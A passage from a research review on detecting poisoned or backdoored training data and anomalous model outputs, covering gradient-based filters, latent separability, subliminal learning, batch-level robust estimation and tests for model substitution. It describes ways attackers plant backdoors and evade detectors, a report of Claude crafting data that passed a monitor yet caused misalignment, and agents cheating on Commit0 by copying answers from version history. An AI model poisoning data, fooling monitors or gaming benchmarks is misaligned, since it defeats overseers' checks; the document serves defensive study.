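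The score is near 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Eight equally strong directions give 0.75. Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples score higher than clean ones. They suggest this is because training on a clean example mostly reinforces what the model has already learned, while training on a poisoned one must also link the trigger to the malicious ending, which spreads the gradient over more directions.

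The cutoff, however, depends on the rest of the data. GradSentry estimates a smooth density for all the scores, looks for one peak near 0 and another near 1, and places the cutoff at the lowest point of the valley between them. If there is no clear valley, it uses a fixed cutoff of 0.7. Dividing the scores at a valley is a simple form of one-dimensional clustering, although Zhao and colleagues call the method clustering-free.

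Choosing the cutoff automatically can fail even when the scores are good. In one test, the scores came from a middle layer instead of the output layer. The best possible cutoff would have given an F1 of 95%, but the automatic one gave 18.18%, the same as flagging every example when 10% are poisoned.

The fixed cutoff is also a problem because the best value differs between models. In tests on FreebaseQA, it was around 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral, but often around 0.80 or higher for Vicuna and Pythia. With those last two models, a cutoff of 0.70 could flag many clean examples.

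When very little of the data is poisoned, a few examples could also move the valley. Suppose 10 poisoned examples form a small peak, and one clean example with an even higher score forms another. If the software doesn't ignore peaks that small, the lowest point may lie between the poisoned examples and the clean one, and GradSentry would then keep all the poisoned examples. This apparently didn't happen in the published tests, since recall was 100% at every proportion of poisoned data.

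On clean data, GradSentry wrongly flagged 0.06% of FreebaseQA and CoQA, 0.6% of NQ and 10.6% of WebQA. Its F1 on WebQA is also only about 70%. With rare-word triggers, it flagged the 340 poisoned WebQA examples and about 270 clean ones, for a precision of 56%. If only 1% of WebQA were poisoned and the false positive rate stayed the same, precision would be about 10%.

### What do the gradients detect?

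These attacks use different triggers but all add the same text to the answer, and this shared text may explain much of the detectors' success. In *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that poisoned examples form compact clusters when only the words in the responses are compared, while clean responses stay dispersed. They attribute the compact clusters to the consistent malicious outputs.

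GradSentry may partly measure something even simpler, the length of the answer. Zhao and colleagues give the output-layer gradient as a sum with one term per token:

gradient = Σₜ (pₜ − yₜ) hₜᵀ

Here pₜ is the model's predicted distribution over tokens, yₜ marks the correct token and hₜ is the hidden state. Each token's term has rank one. If training covers only the answer, as is common, a five-token answer, about the average length in these datasets, produces at most five nonzero singular values, so its score can't exceed log 5 / log 16, or 0.58. The malicious ending adds about a dozen tokens, which raises the maximum score to 1.

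This could explain why the separation is so clear, but it also suggests two weaknesses. A long clean answer might score as high as a poisoned one, and an attacker who replaces a short correct answer with a short wrong one might escape detection. Comparing poisoned answers with clean ones of the same length would show how much of the signal comes from length.

Zhao and colleagues tested an attack designed to evade GradSentry. The attack adds two ordinary sentences to the prompt and puts the first 50% or 70% of the correct answer before the malicious text. GradSentry's recall remained 100%. But the basic attack already puts the malicious text after a complete answer, so shortening that answer is unlikely to make the poison harder to detect. They acknowledge that an attacker could instead search directly for poisoned texts with low scores, but leave that attack for future work.

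Other kinds of poisoning may be harder to filter. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested six data-level defences and concluded that poisoning can survive them. In some tests, the defender knew the exact attack and its target.

### From thousands of examples to millions

Pretraining datasets are far larger than fine-tuning datasets, but the number of poisoned documents needed for an attack does not grow with dataset size, and about 250 can be enough. Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

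They found the same pattern with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, and again when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the training that usually follows, or whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data.

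If the number of poisoned documents stays constant, a detector's precision falls as the dataset grows. Suppose a filter catches all 250 poisoned documents in a dataset of one million, but also flags 1% of the clean ones. That is about 9,998 clean documents, so the filter's precision is 250/10,248, or 2.4%. With 100 million documents, its precision would be 0.025%.

The table shows the precision for a million documents at several false positive rates, again with perfect recall:

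| False positive rate | Clean documents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10.6% (GradSentry on clean WebQA) | 106,000 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,998 | 2.4% |
| 0.06% (GradSentry on clean FreebaseQA) | 600 | 29% |
| 0.025% | 250 | 50% |

The 29% precision is very uncertain. GradSentry's false-alarm rate on FreebaseQA is based on three false alarms among 5,000 examples, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate corresponds to a precision from about 12% to 67%. The rate was also measured on short question-answer pairs, while web documents vary much more. Zhao and colleagues say that using the method for pretraining needs further study.

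Deleting 1% of a million documents would probably do little harm, whereas reading all 10,248 at a minute each would take about 170 hours.

Poisoned documents are also harder to find by clustering at this scale. Comparing every pair in a set of a million documents would take about 500 billion comparisons. By the earlier visibility formula for PCA, 250 poisoned documents in a 768-dimensional embedding would have to be shifted by about 10.5 standard deviations to be visible among a million documents, and by about 33 to be visible among 100 million.

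A filter can still stop an attack without catching every poisoned document. Since 100 documents were too few for the gibberish backdoor, removing 150 of the 250 might have been enough to stop it. But an attacker can compensate by submitting more. If a filter catches 90% of poisoned documents, 250 out of 2,500 will still get through.

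## Must harmful data form a cluster at all?

Harmful data does not have to form a cluster. In many known attacks the poisoned examples do form their own group, but a backdoor can work without one, and some harmful data is almost impossible to tell from clean data when each example is examined individually.

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and many of the other detectors described above rely on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean examples are separated in a trained model's representations. Whether this assumption holds is an empirical question, and the answer can vary with the attack, model and layer.

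### Why separation is plausible

A backdoored model behaves differently when the trigger is present, so something inside it must differ between triggered and ordinary inputs. The difference should be large when the poisoned examples have false labels, as with the stop signs labelled as speed limit signs. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) reports that poisoned examples form a separable group in many attacks with false labels. It also reports that attackers can craft correctly labelled poison that lies on or near the clean data, which defeats simple filters.

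The argument shows only that a difference must exist, but clustering also needs that difference to be large compared with the ordinary variation in the data. Suppose a trigger shifts an example by 6 standard deviations along one direction of a 768-number representation. A network that has learned this direction from the labels can put a cutoff halfway and misjudge only about 0.1% of inputs. PCA has no labels, and with 10 poisoned examples among 1,000 it needs a shift of about 9.4 standard deviations to find the direction. So a backdoor can work almost perfectly even when PCA fails to reveal the poisoned examples.

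Something similar can happen even when the attacker doesn't try to hide. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) tested activation clustering on a simple backdoor in speech models with four tasks, which were transcribing speech and recognising the speaker's emotion, gender and age. Splitting the target class into two clusters did not isolate the poison in any of the four tasks, and the clusters mostly followed the speaker's gender instead. Splitting it into four did isolate the poison, but the researchers found that number by trial and error, knowing which examples were poisoned. Some of the other clusters were just as distinct, including one in which 84% of the recordings were of people saying "It's eleven o'clock".

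*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi et al., 2023) showed that attackers who control only some of the training data can plant backdoors that evade detectors that rely on separating poisoned data from clean data. The backdoors had a high success rate and caused almost no loss of accuracy on clean inputs.

New defences still rely on the assumption that harmful data form a cluster. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) calls this assumption reasonable because backdoor examples "are expected to form distinguishable latent patterns", but that reason comes close to restating the assumption.

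### A backdoor or a feature?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that the problem extends beyond one family of detectors. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, without changing the labels. Models trained on the altered collection were more likely to predict "cat" when a picture contained a hat. Yet a picture of a cat in a hat, labelled "cat", could also appear in a dataset that nobody had tampered with.

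Sometimes an attacker doesn't have to change the training data. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a model trained on the original ImageNet classify the picture as "tennis ball". Deer antlers have a similar effect in models trained on CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most types of injected backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data.

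Robust statistics can separate good data from bad because it assumes something about the good data, for instance that its distribution is roughly bell-shaped. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs. Without one, a detector can't distinguish a trigger from an ordinary feature such as a tennis ball, because both are patterns that some examples share and that predict their label. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every detector must assume something about the clean data or the attack, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Other defences assume that the trigger is small or, like incompatibility clustering, that training on poison doesn't help a model with clean examples. Correctly labelled poison can violate the assumption behind incompatibility clustering.

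Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that no method can detect all backdoors without some knowledge of the adversary, unless the data can take only very few values. They stress that detection can still work in specific cases. The related argument by Khaddaj and colleagues seems best read the same way. It shows that a detector needs some assumption, but not how often latent separability holds.

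Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. For a given feature, let g(k) be the model's average output on an example with that feature, after training on exactly k other examples that have it. The output here measures how strongly the model favours the example's label. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more such example helps with the others. A working trigger has to be strong at some k, because the model does badly on triggered examples when it has seen none and well when it has seen them all. And if some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor than the attacker's, so a defender would have no reason to flag the attacker's first.

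The detector that follows from this has four steps:

1. Train 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data.
2. For each example, fit a linear formula that predicts the output on it from which other examples were in the training half. The weights estimate how much each training example helps.
3. Search many times for groups of examples that help each other unusually much.
4. Remove the examples that appear in these groups most often.

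This is still a search for a group, but based on the examples' effects in training instead of their positions in a network's activations. Khaddaj and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with eight attacks that poisoned 1.5% to 10% of the data. The table shows how often the retrained model classified triggered test images correctly:

| Attacks | No defence | Activation clustering | Incompatibility clustering | Strongest feature |
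|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels (4) | 11–50% | 11–49% | 85–86% | 83–85% |
| Correct labels, adversarially altered images (2) | 42–76% | 51–83% | 86% | 84–85% |
| Correct labels, no such alteration (2) | 52–72% | 57–73% | 71–82% | 84–85% |

Activation clustering did almost nothing against false labels. In two of those attacks, the poison made up 5% of the dataset, or about a third of the target class if it all went into one class. Guo and colleagues found that the method worked well at that share on handwritten digits.

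The new detector was the only one that worked against all eight attacks, but incompatibility clustering did slightly better against six of them. The new detector removed at least 10% of the data each time, so when 1.5% of the data was poisoned, its precision was at most 15%. Accuracy on clean images fell by about 1.6 to 3.3 points.

The assumption can also fail. In one of the attacks with 5% poison, the strength measure barely separated poisoned from clean examples, with an AUC of 0.61. The models were trained on half of the data, which already contained more than enough poison for the backdoor to work, so one more poisoned example made no difference. Training them on 30% of the data instead raised the AUC to 0.99. Khaddaj and colleagues could identify the cause because they knew which examples were poisoned.

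### Poison that needs clean data

A feature's strength also depends on the rest of the training data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned examples with little effect on their own can create a reliable backdoor when combined with clean examples of the same task and format.

In their main experiment, they told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only plain lists of numbers, so the data contained no German. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model answered in German to 72% of prompts from Michael and none from other users.

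Longer training doesn't explain this. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, and with twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate of German was at most 4%. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was zero when all were clean, 59% when 30% were poisoned, and zero when all were poisoned.

Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings:

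| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poisoned examples, no added clean data | With clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b answers in German | 0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3-8B writes like a 19th-century person, after training on archaic bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3-8B gives misaligned answers, after training on examples of gaming a test | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| A small image classifier reads other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

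In the third row, the number of poisoned examples fell from 970 to 194, because the total stayed the same, and misalignment still rose.

They explain the effect with ridge regression, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients. The model has one feature for the task (continuing lists) and a much smaller one for the trigger (the name). In the poisoned data the two always occur together, so either could account for the trait. The larger feature can do so with a smaller coefficient, so the penalty favours the task. An ordinary chat prompt doesn't contain the task, and the trait therefore doesn't appear there. Clean lists show that the task also occurs without the trait, which leaves the name as the explanation. The fraction of the trait that appears when Michael asks an ordinary question is

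L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly the penalty holds back the task and the trigger. With their illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples raises it to 76%.

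The formula also fits the finding that unrelated clean data doesn't help a model learn the trait. When general instructions replaced all the clean lists, the German answers disappeared. But the formula can't explain why Gemma learned the trait from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean ones. The experiments also mostly used two small language models, and the researchers constructed the poison themselves.

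A detector that scores examples one by one can therefore understate what a model learns from a dataset. The backdoor works most of the time when 100,000 clean lists accompany the suspect examples and is absent without them, but a score computed from a single example is the same in both cases. Training a test model on the suspect examples alone would also miss the backdoor. Clustering could perhaps gather the prompts that mention Michael, but a group of number lists for one user looks harmless. Removing the names from all the examples eliminated the German answers in all nine settings tested. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing such marks of a source before mixing data, but they haven't tested this as a defence.

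### When the text doesn't show the signal

The German lists are an example of subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. A teacher model with some trait, such as a love of cats, writes data that has nothing to do with the trait, and a student model trained on that data acquires the trait. The student generally has to start from the same base model as the teacher. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that the effect appeared reliably in the original experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and with Qwen2.5-7B. Its title attributes the effect to LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices instead of the whole network. But Clarke and colleagues saw the trait pass to Gemma even when they trained all its weights, though in most of those runs the trait later faded.

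Subliminal learning limits any method that groups texts by what they say. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teachers paraphrased ordinary text faithfully. A teacher that loved dolphins raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18 when it contradicted that preference. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), a classifier trained to tell a panda-loving teacher's number lists from control lists reached an AUC of only 0.53. Clustering the same features would be unlikely to do better, since it doesn't use the labels. Ordinary, readable training data can also get past a filter. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that Claude, allowed to practise against a monitor like those Anthropic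 uses in production, wrote training data that passed the monitor and still made a small research model misaligned.

The data must contain some signal, because the student learns from it, but activations look like a poor place to search. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) compared a model's average activations on subliminal and control lists and found no trace of the teacher's preferred animal. Average gradients did point towards the animal when the researchers had created the preference by adding a vector to the teacher's activations, clearly in Gemma and less so in Llama. Gradients showed nothing when the researchers had used a written instruction instead. Even the partial success depended on knowing which animals to look for.

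Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, are more optimistic about activations. They averaged a dataset's hidden states, added the average to the activations of a model not yet trained on that dataset, and measured how its answers changed. For a dataset that raised a preference for pandas from 13% to 30%, the method predicted 26%. For one that raised a preference for Ronald Reagan from 9% to 98%, it predicted 22%. For New York, it predicted a rise from 76% to 83%, but training lowered the preference to 3%. They tried several strengths for the added average and reported the best result, so a user who doesn't already know the effect of training should expect less accurate predictions. They didn't test mixtures of biased and normal data.

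Part of the difficulty may be that a few tokens carry most of the signal. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) used gradients to estimate how much each token or whole example contributed to a model's preference. In one test, training on the top 10% of tokens produced the full effect. Their best method ranked tokens usefully for all three models but ranked whole examples well for only one. A detector that represents each example by a single list of numbers may dilute the signal in the same way. The paper's methods also require the defender to name the behaviour in advance.

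The changes that training makes to a model's weights look more promising. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher. They reasoned that the teacher's trait should change the weights in much the same way each time, while the skills for different tasks should not. They estimated the trait's direction as S⁻¹Δ̄, scaled to length 1, where Δ̄ is the average change and S is the covariance of the changes across datasets. Multiplying by S⁻¹ suppresses whatever differs between tasks. With nine datasets, they found a direction that removed the animal preference from a model trained on a tenth dataset, without harming its performance on the task. Exaggerating the direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so a defender could discover the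 trait without guessing it. However, the method returns a direction even if there is no trait.

Other methods also examine a finished model or a whole dataset, and they don't identify which examples to delete. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports near-perfect detection, with an AUC of at least 0.996, when the trait is a preference for a particular token. The same method failed to detect a behaviour carried elsewhere in the model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) searches for a written prompt that could explain the data, and recovers the teacher's trait even from some mixtures with unrelated data.

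### Is it enough to stop careless attackers and accidents?

A defender could reply that a detector may be worth running even if it misses some harmful data. It could still make attacks harder or catch contamination that nobody tried to hide.

There is some evidence that hiding poisoned examples can weaken the backdoor or lower the model's accuracy on clean images. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Khaddaj and colleagues, with 1.5% of the data poisoned, attacks with false labels cut accuracy on triggered images to 20% and 50%, while the one with correct labels cut it only to 76%. Keeping the labels correct therefore gives the attacker a weaker backdoor for the same number of examples. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tested an attack that tries to make poisoned examples resemble clean ones inside the network. It succeeded 81% of the time, but the model was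 right on only 76% of clean images. With the paper's defence, attack success fell to 2% and clean accuracy rose to 90%. The paper's explanation is that the disguise depends on a special training objective, which a defender has no reason to use.

Qi and colleagues' result is strong evidence on the other side, because their attacks lost almost no accuracy and didn't require control of training. The effort of working out such an attack also falls mainly on whoever does it first. An attacker doesn't need much data to start, since Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents. Detectors based on separation probably stop people who copy the simplest attacks, but there is little evidence that they deter a skilled attacker.

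The case for using clustering is stronger when contamination is accidental, because nobody designs an accident to evade a filter. Some accidents also leave obvious marks, like the repeated birthday cake caption that Huang and colleagues found. Accidental contamination can be harmful. Gleave and Pelrine, of the research group FAR.AI, and their colleagues tested 24 language models against threats that included imperfect data curation, and found that larger models were more susceptible to bad data.

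Subliminal learning can also happen by accident. A company might use a model with an unnoticed bias to write training data for its successor, and the data would contain no duplicates, false labels or odd phrases for a filter to find. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like That* suggests recording which model produced each piece of data and testing that model directly.

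## Can whole batches, of data or of model outputs, be judged more reliably?

Whole batches can be judged more reliably than single examples if the anomaly is concentrated in a few batches. A batch is a set of examples or outputs that share a source, such as one contributor, one file or one model. A shift too small to notice in any single example can be obvious in the average of a hundred examples from the same source. The advantage disappears if the anomalous examples are spread thinly over all sources, or if normal sources differ from each other as much as the anomalous one differs from them.

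### Averaging over a source

Averaging the scores of m independent examples leaves a shared shift unchanged but divides the random noise by √m. In the running example, suppose each of 10 contributors sent 100 of the 1,000 training examples, and the team gives each one a score with a standard deviation of 1 in clean data. If all of one contributor's scores are 0.5 too high, the team can't pick out the bad examples one by one, because a random bad example outscores a random clean one only 64% of the time. But the average of 100 clean scores has a standard deviation of 0.1, so this contributor's average is 5 standard deviations too high.

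An attacker doesn't have to shift every example, though. If a share ρ of the batch is poisoned and the poison raises a score by s, the batch average rises by ρs, which is ρ√m × s in standard deviations of the average. Averaging therefore makes the poison stand out more only if ρ is above 1/√m, or 10% for a batch of 100. The table shows three ways of distributing the same total shift, in standard deviations:

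| Where the shift is | One affected example | Average of an affected batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in all 100 examples from one contributor | 0.5 | 5 |
| 5 in 10 examples from one contributor | 5 | 5 |
| 5 in one example from each of the 10 contributors | 5 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the batch average stands out no more than each poisoned example does. Comparing batches still helps a little because there are only 10 averages. The highest of 10 clean averages is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 3.2 for the highest of 1,000 clean examples. In the third row, all 10 averages rise by the same amount, so comparing contributors with each other doesn't reveal the poisoning.

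The gain is just as large when nobody knows the direction of the shift. With 768 independent dimensions, a single example has to be shifted by about 11 standard deviations before its distance from the centre is clearly unusual. If all 100 examples in a batch share the shift, a shift of about 1.1 standard deviations is enough.

Honest contributors also differ from one another, and averaging more examples doesn't remove those differences. If their true averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, a contributor whose scores are 0.5 too high is at most 1.7 standard deviations from the rest, even with unlimited examples from each.

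### Learning from untrusted batches

*Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) analyzes how much batches can help when an attacker controls some of them. One example is a phone keyboard that learns from millions of users which word a misspelling stands for. Each user's typing is a batch too small to learn from alone, and some users may try to sabotage the result.

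In their model, the goal is to estimate a true distribution p over a finite list of outcomes, such as words. Each user sends a batch of m examples. In a share 1 − ε of the batches, the examples are independent draws from a distribution within distance η of p. Distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes, so it ranges from 0 to 2. The other batches can contain anything, and an attacker may write them after seeing all the good ones.

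Qiao and Valiant proved that the best achievable error is on the order of η + ε/√m. They also proved that no method has a better-than-even chance of getting the error below

2η + ε/√(2m)

even with infinitely many batches. If 10% of the batches are bad, each has 100 examples, and the honest users are identical (η = 0), this limit is 0.007.

Without batches, no method could guarantee an error below 0.1. Jain and Orlitsky (2019), in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, explain why using an example with two possible data sources. One always produces outcome A, while the other produces A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. An attacker who controls 10% of the examples can add Bs to data from the first source until they look exactly like data from the second. The two distributions are 0.2 apart, so any estimate is at least 0.1 away from one of them.

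Batches make this attack harder. Suppose half of all honest examples have some property. The share in honest batches of 100 then varies with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If an attacker who controls a tenth of the batches raises the share in those batches to 60%, the batches look fairly normal, but the overall share rises only from 50% to 51%. Raising it to 90% would bring the overall share to 54%, but the attacker's batches would then be 8 standard deviations from the honest average and easy to remove.

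The limit also depends heavily on how alike honest users are. With η = 0.05, it rises from 0.007 to 0.107, which is no better than the limit without batches.

### Finding the bad batches

The running time of Qiao and Valiant's main algorithm grows exponentially with the number of outcomes, and its guarantee holds only when fewer than one in 900 batches are bad. Jain and Orlitsky found a fast method whose guarantee holds when up to 40% of batches are bad.

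One difficulty is that a batch can look very unusual just because it is small. If an honest user draws 100 words evenly from a vocabulary of 10,000, the word frequencies in the batch are at least 1.98 away from the true ones, and the largest possible distance is 2. Jain and Orlitsky therefore compare batches on sets of outcomes, such as all the words in some subset of the vocabulary:

1. Find a set of outcomes whose share varies more between batches than chance would explain.
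2. Give each batch a score, the squared difference between its share and the median share. Small differences count as zero.
3. Delete batches at random, with probability proportional to their scores, until the total score is low.
4. Repeat until no set of outcomes varies too much, then pool the remaining batches.

In the example above, suppose the share is about 80% in a tenth of the batches. The standard deviation between batches then roughly doubles, from 5 to 10 percentage points, so step 1 would detect this set. Because 200 outcomes form about 10⁶⁰ possible sets, the algorithm uses an approximation, which finds a set whose excess variation is at least 56% of the largest possible.

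Jain and Orlitsky proved that, under the model's assumptions and with enough batches, each deletion has at least a 95% chance of removing a bad batch. Few clustering detectors have a guarantee of this kind.

The guarantee for the final estimate is much weaker at realistic sizes. It limits the error to 100ε√(log(1/ε)/m), which is about 1.5 when 10% of batches are bad (ε = 0.1) and each batch has 100 examples (m = 100). Pooling all the batches without deleting any would give an error of at most 0.2, apart from sampling noise. The guarantee is better than that only when each batch has at least about 6,000 examples.

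In simulations, the method did far better than its guarantee. With batches of 1,000, it was nearly as accurate as an estimator given a list of the bad batches. But one of these simulations had 80,000 good batches, so a team with 10 contributors can't expect similar results. Attackers did the most damage at a moderate distance from the truth, because the algorithm removed more distant ones and closer ones did little harm.

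Chen, Li and Moitra (2019) independently found another family of algorithms in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches*. These take much longer to run in general, but they can use knowledge of the distribution's shape. If a few simple curves describe the distribution well, as with demand at a series of rising prices, the number of batches needed hardly grows with the number of outcomes.

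All these methods need most of the batches to be good. Qiao and Valiant point out that if half or more are bad, an attacker can make them look like honest data from a different source, and nothing in the data shows which source is real. An algorithm could then only offer several candidate answers or rely on a small verified sample. An attacker who can open many accounts might easily reach a majority.

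The methods also fail if every batch contains a little poison, because then there are no good batches. A good estimate of a distribution doesn't rule out a backdoor. An error of 0.007 is equivalent to changing about 350 examples out of 100,000, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents for their attack.

### Comparing a batch with a trusted one

If the team has a batch that it trusts, it can test whether another batch comes from the same distribution. This kind of two-sample test doesn't need clusters. A common choice is maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which starts from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two examples are. For batches A and B,

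MMD² = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two batches is close to zero if they have the same source. To get a p-value, the team mixes the two batches, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives an MMD at least as large as that of the original batches.

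*AgentProv* (2026) applies MMD to an AI agent's choices of tools. Its kernel is 1 if two choices for the same kind of task are identical and 0 otherwise, so the test can detect any difference in how often the agent picks each tool, given enough samples. But if one agent picks a tool 50% of the time and another picks it 60% of the time, a standard test needs almost 400 choices from each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This chance is called the test's power.

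*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses MMD to check whether companies that sell access to a language model run the one they advertise. Its best kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token or character. A kernel that counts only identical answers can in principle detect any difference, but it has little power in small samples because two long answers are almost never identical.

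The test compared answers from the original models with answers from altered versions, using 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt. The alterations were watermarks and several ways of storing the model's weights with less precision. The median power was 77.4% at the 5% significance level, but it was much lower for the mildest loss of precision. When another model had replaced the original, the test almost always detected the change, but its power was about 75% for some pairs of similar Llama models.

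The test also detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time after a single pass through the data, even when the data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A team could use such a test to find out that a contributor's data changed a model, but harmless data changes it too.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin then tested 31 commercial services in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 gave different answers from the published model. Each test cost less than a dollar.

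### A few bad outputs in a large batch

A dishonest company could also send just a tenth of the requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) studies this case. Honest companies run the same model with different settings, such as the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. A fair test must accept all these variations, so it needs a higher threshold. MMD and a test described in *DiFR* (2025) both had a power of zero when another model answered 10% of 200 requests. The *DiFR* test compares each answer with about 100 answers from a trusted copy of the model and checks whether the ranks are evenly distributed.

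API-TAIL looks for extreme individual answers instead. It gives each answer the score

z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

where sₜ measures how improbable the token at position t is under the advertised model, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the expected value and variance of that measure. The method first adjusts the assumed temperature until the scores average about zero, which removes shifts that affect the whole batch. It then counts the scores above 3. A normal approximation predicts only about 0.3 of them in 200 honest answers. If 20 answers come from another model and a quarter of those score above 3, the count rises by 5. The approach resembles higher criticism, which also relies on an excess of extreme values.

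The threshold is high enough to keep false alarms at about 5% under each of 16 to 19 honest settings. On 26 real services that appeared honest, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. The table shows the power of the test:

| Advertised model | 5% replaced, 200 requests | 10% replaced, 200 requests | 25% replaced, 200 requests | 10% replaced, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short answers | 9% | 33% | 73% | 62% |
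| Qwen, long answers | 19% | 69% | 98% | 93% |
| Gemma, short answers | 29% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma, long answers | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the Qwen tests, the substitute was an older Qwen model run by another company. When the same older model ran on its developer's own platform instead, the test's power on long answers was 0% with 10% of answers replaced and 7% with 25% replaced. Running the same substitute differently can therefore make it almost undetectable.

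A team testing contributors' data has a similar problem. It has to decide how much honest contributors' data may differ, and it can learn little about that from a single trusted batch.

### Comparing the behaviour of AI agents

A two-sample test gives one number for a whole batch, so it doesn't show which outputs to read. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, present a tool that compares groups of agent runs and directs a human reviewer to the actions that distinguish them. The groups can be different models on the same task or one model on different tasks. The tool works as follows:

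1. Split each run into actions, such as opening a file or running a command.
2. Have a language model summarise each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why, without the names of particular projects.
3. Turn each summary into an embedding of 3,072 numbers.
4. Project the embeddings onto a two-dimensional map with t-SNE.
5. Estimate how densely each group covers each part of the map, and subtract the average density of the other groups.
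6. Suggest actions to read, favouring areas where the chosen group is unusually dense and actions far from those already on the list.

The reviewer then decides whether the behaviour is a problem. This avoids having to decide which cluster is bad by its size or shape.

Zhong and colleagues used Hodoscope to find a flaw in Commit0, a test in which agents have to rewrite code that the test's designers removed from a project. The project's version history still contained the original code. The map showed a group of actions in which the model MiniMax-M2.5 looked through this history, and the researchers found that it was copying the answers. After the maintainers removed the history, the scores of five models fell:

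| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

All these scores are multiples of one sixteenth, so there were probably 16 tasks, and four of the models lost only two tasks each. Chance could explain some of those drops. The evidence for MiniMax-M2.5 is stronger because it lost five tasks, the researchers saw it copying, and its running time almost quadrupled after the fix.

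To measure the saving in review work, they counted how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first confirmed case of cheating. Besides Commit0, they used ImpossibleBench, whose tasks an agent can pass only by cheating, and runs of the iQuest coding model in which the version history also contained answers. These are averages over 10 repeats:

| Order of reading | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest |
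|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With cheaper language models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope therefore cut the reading by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random order. These figures assume the reviewer is already looking at the right group. A reviewer who doesn't know which of five models is cheating may have to check all five. Finding the first case quickly also doesn't show that the reviewer would find every kind of cheating.

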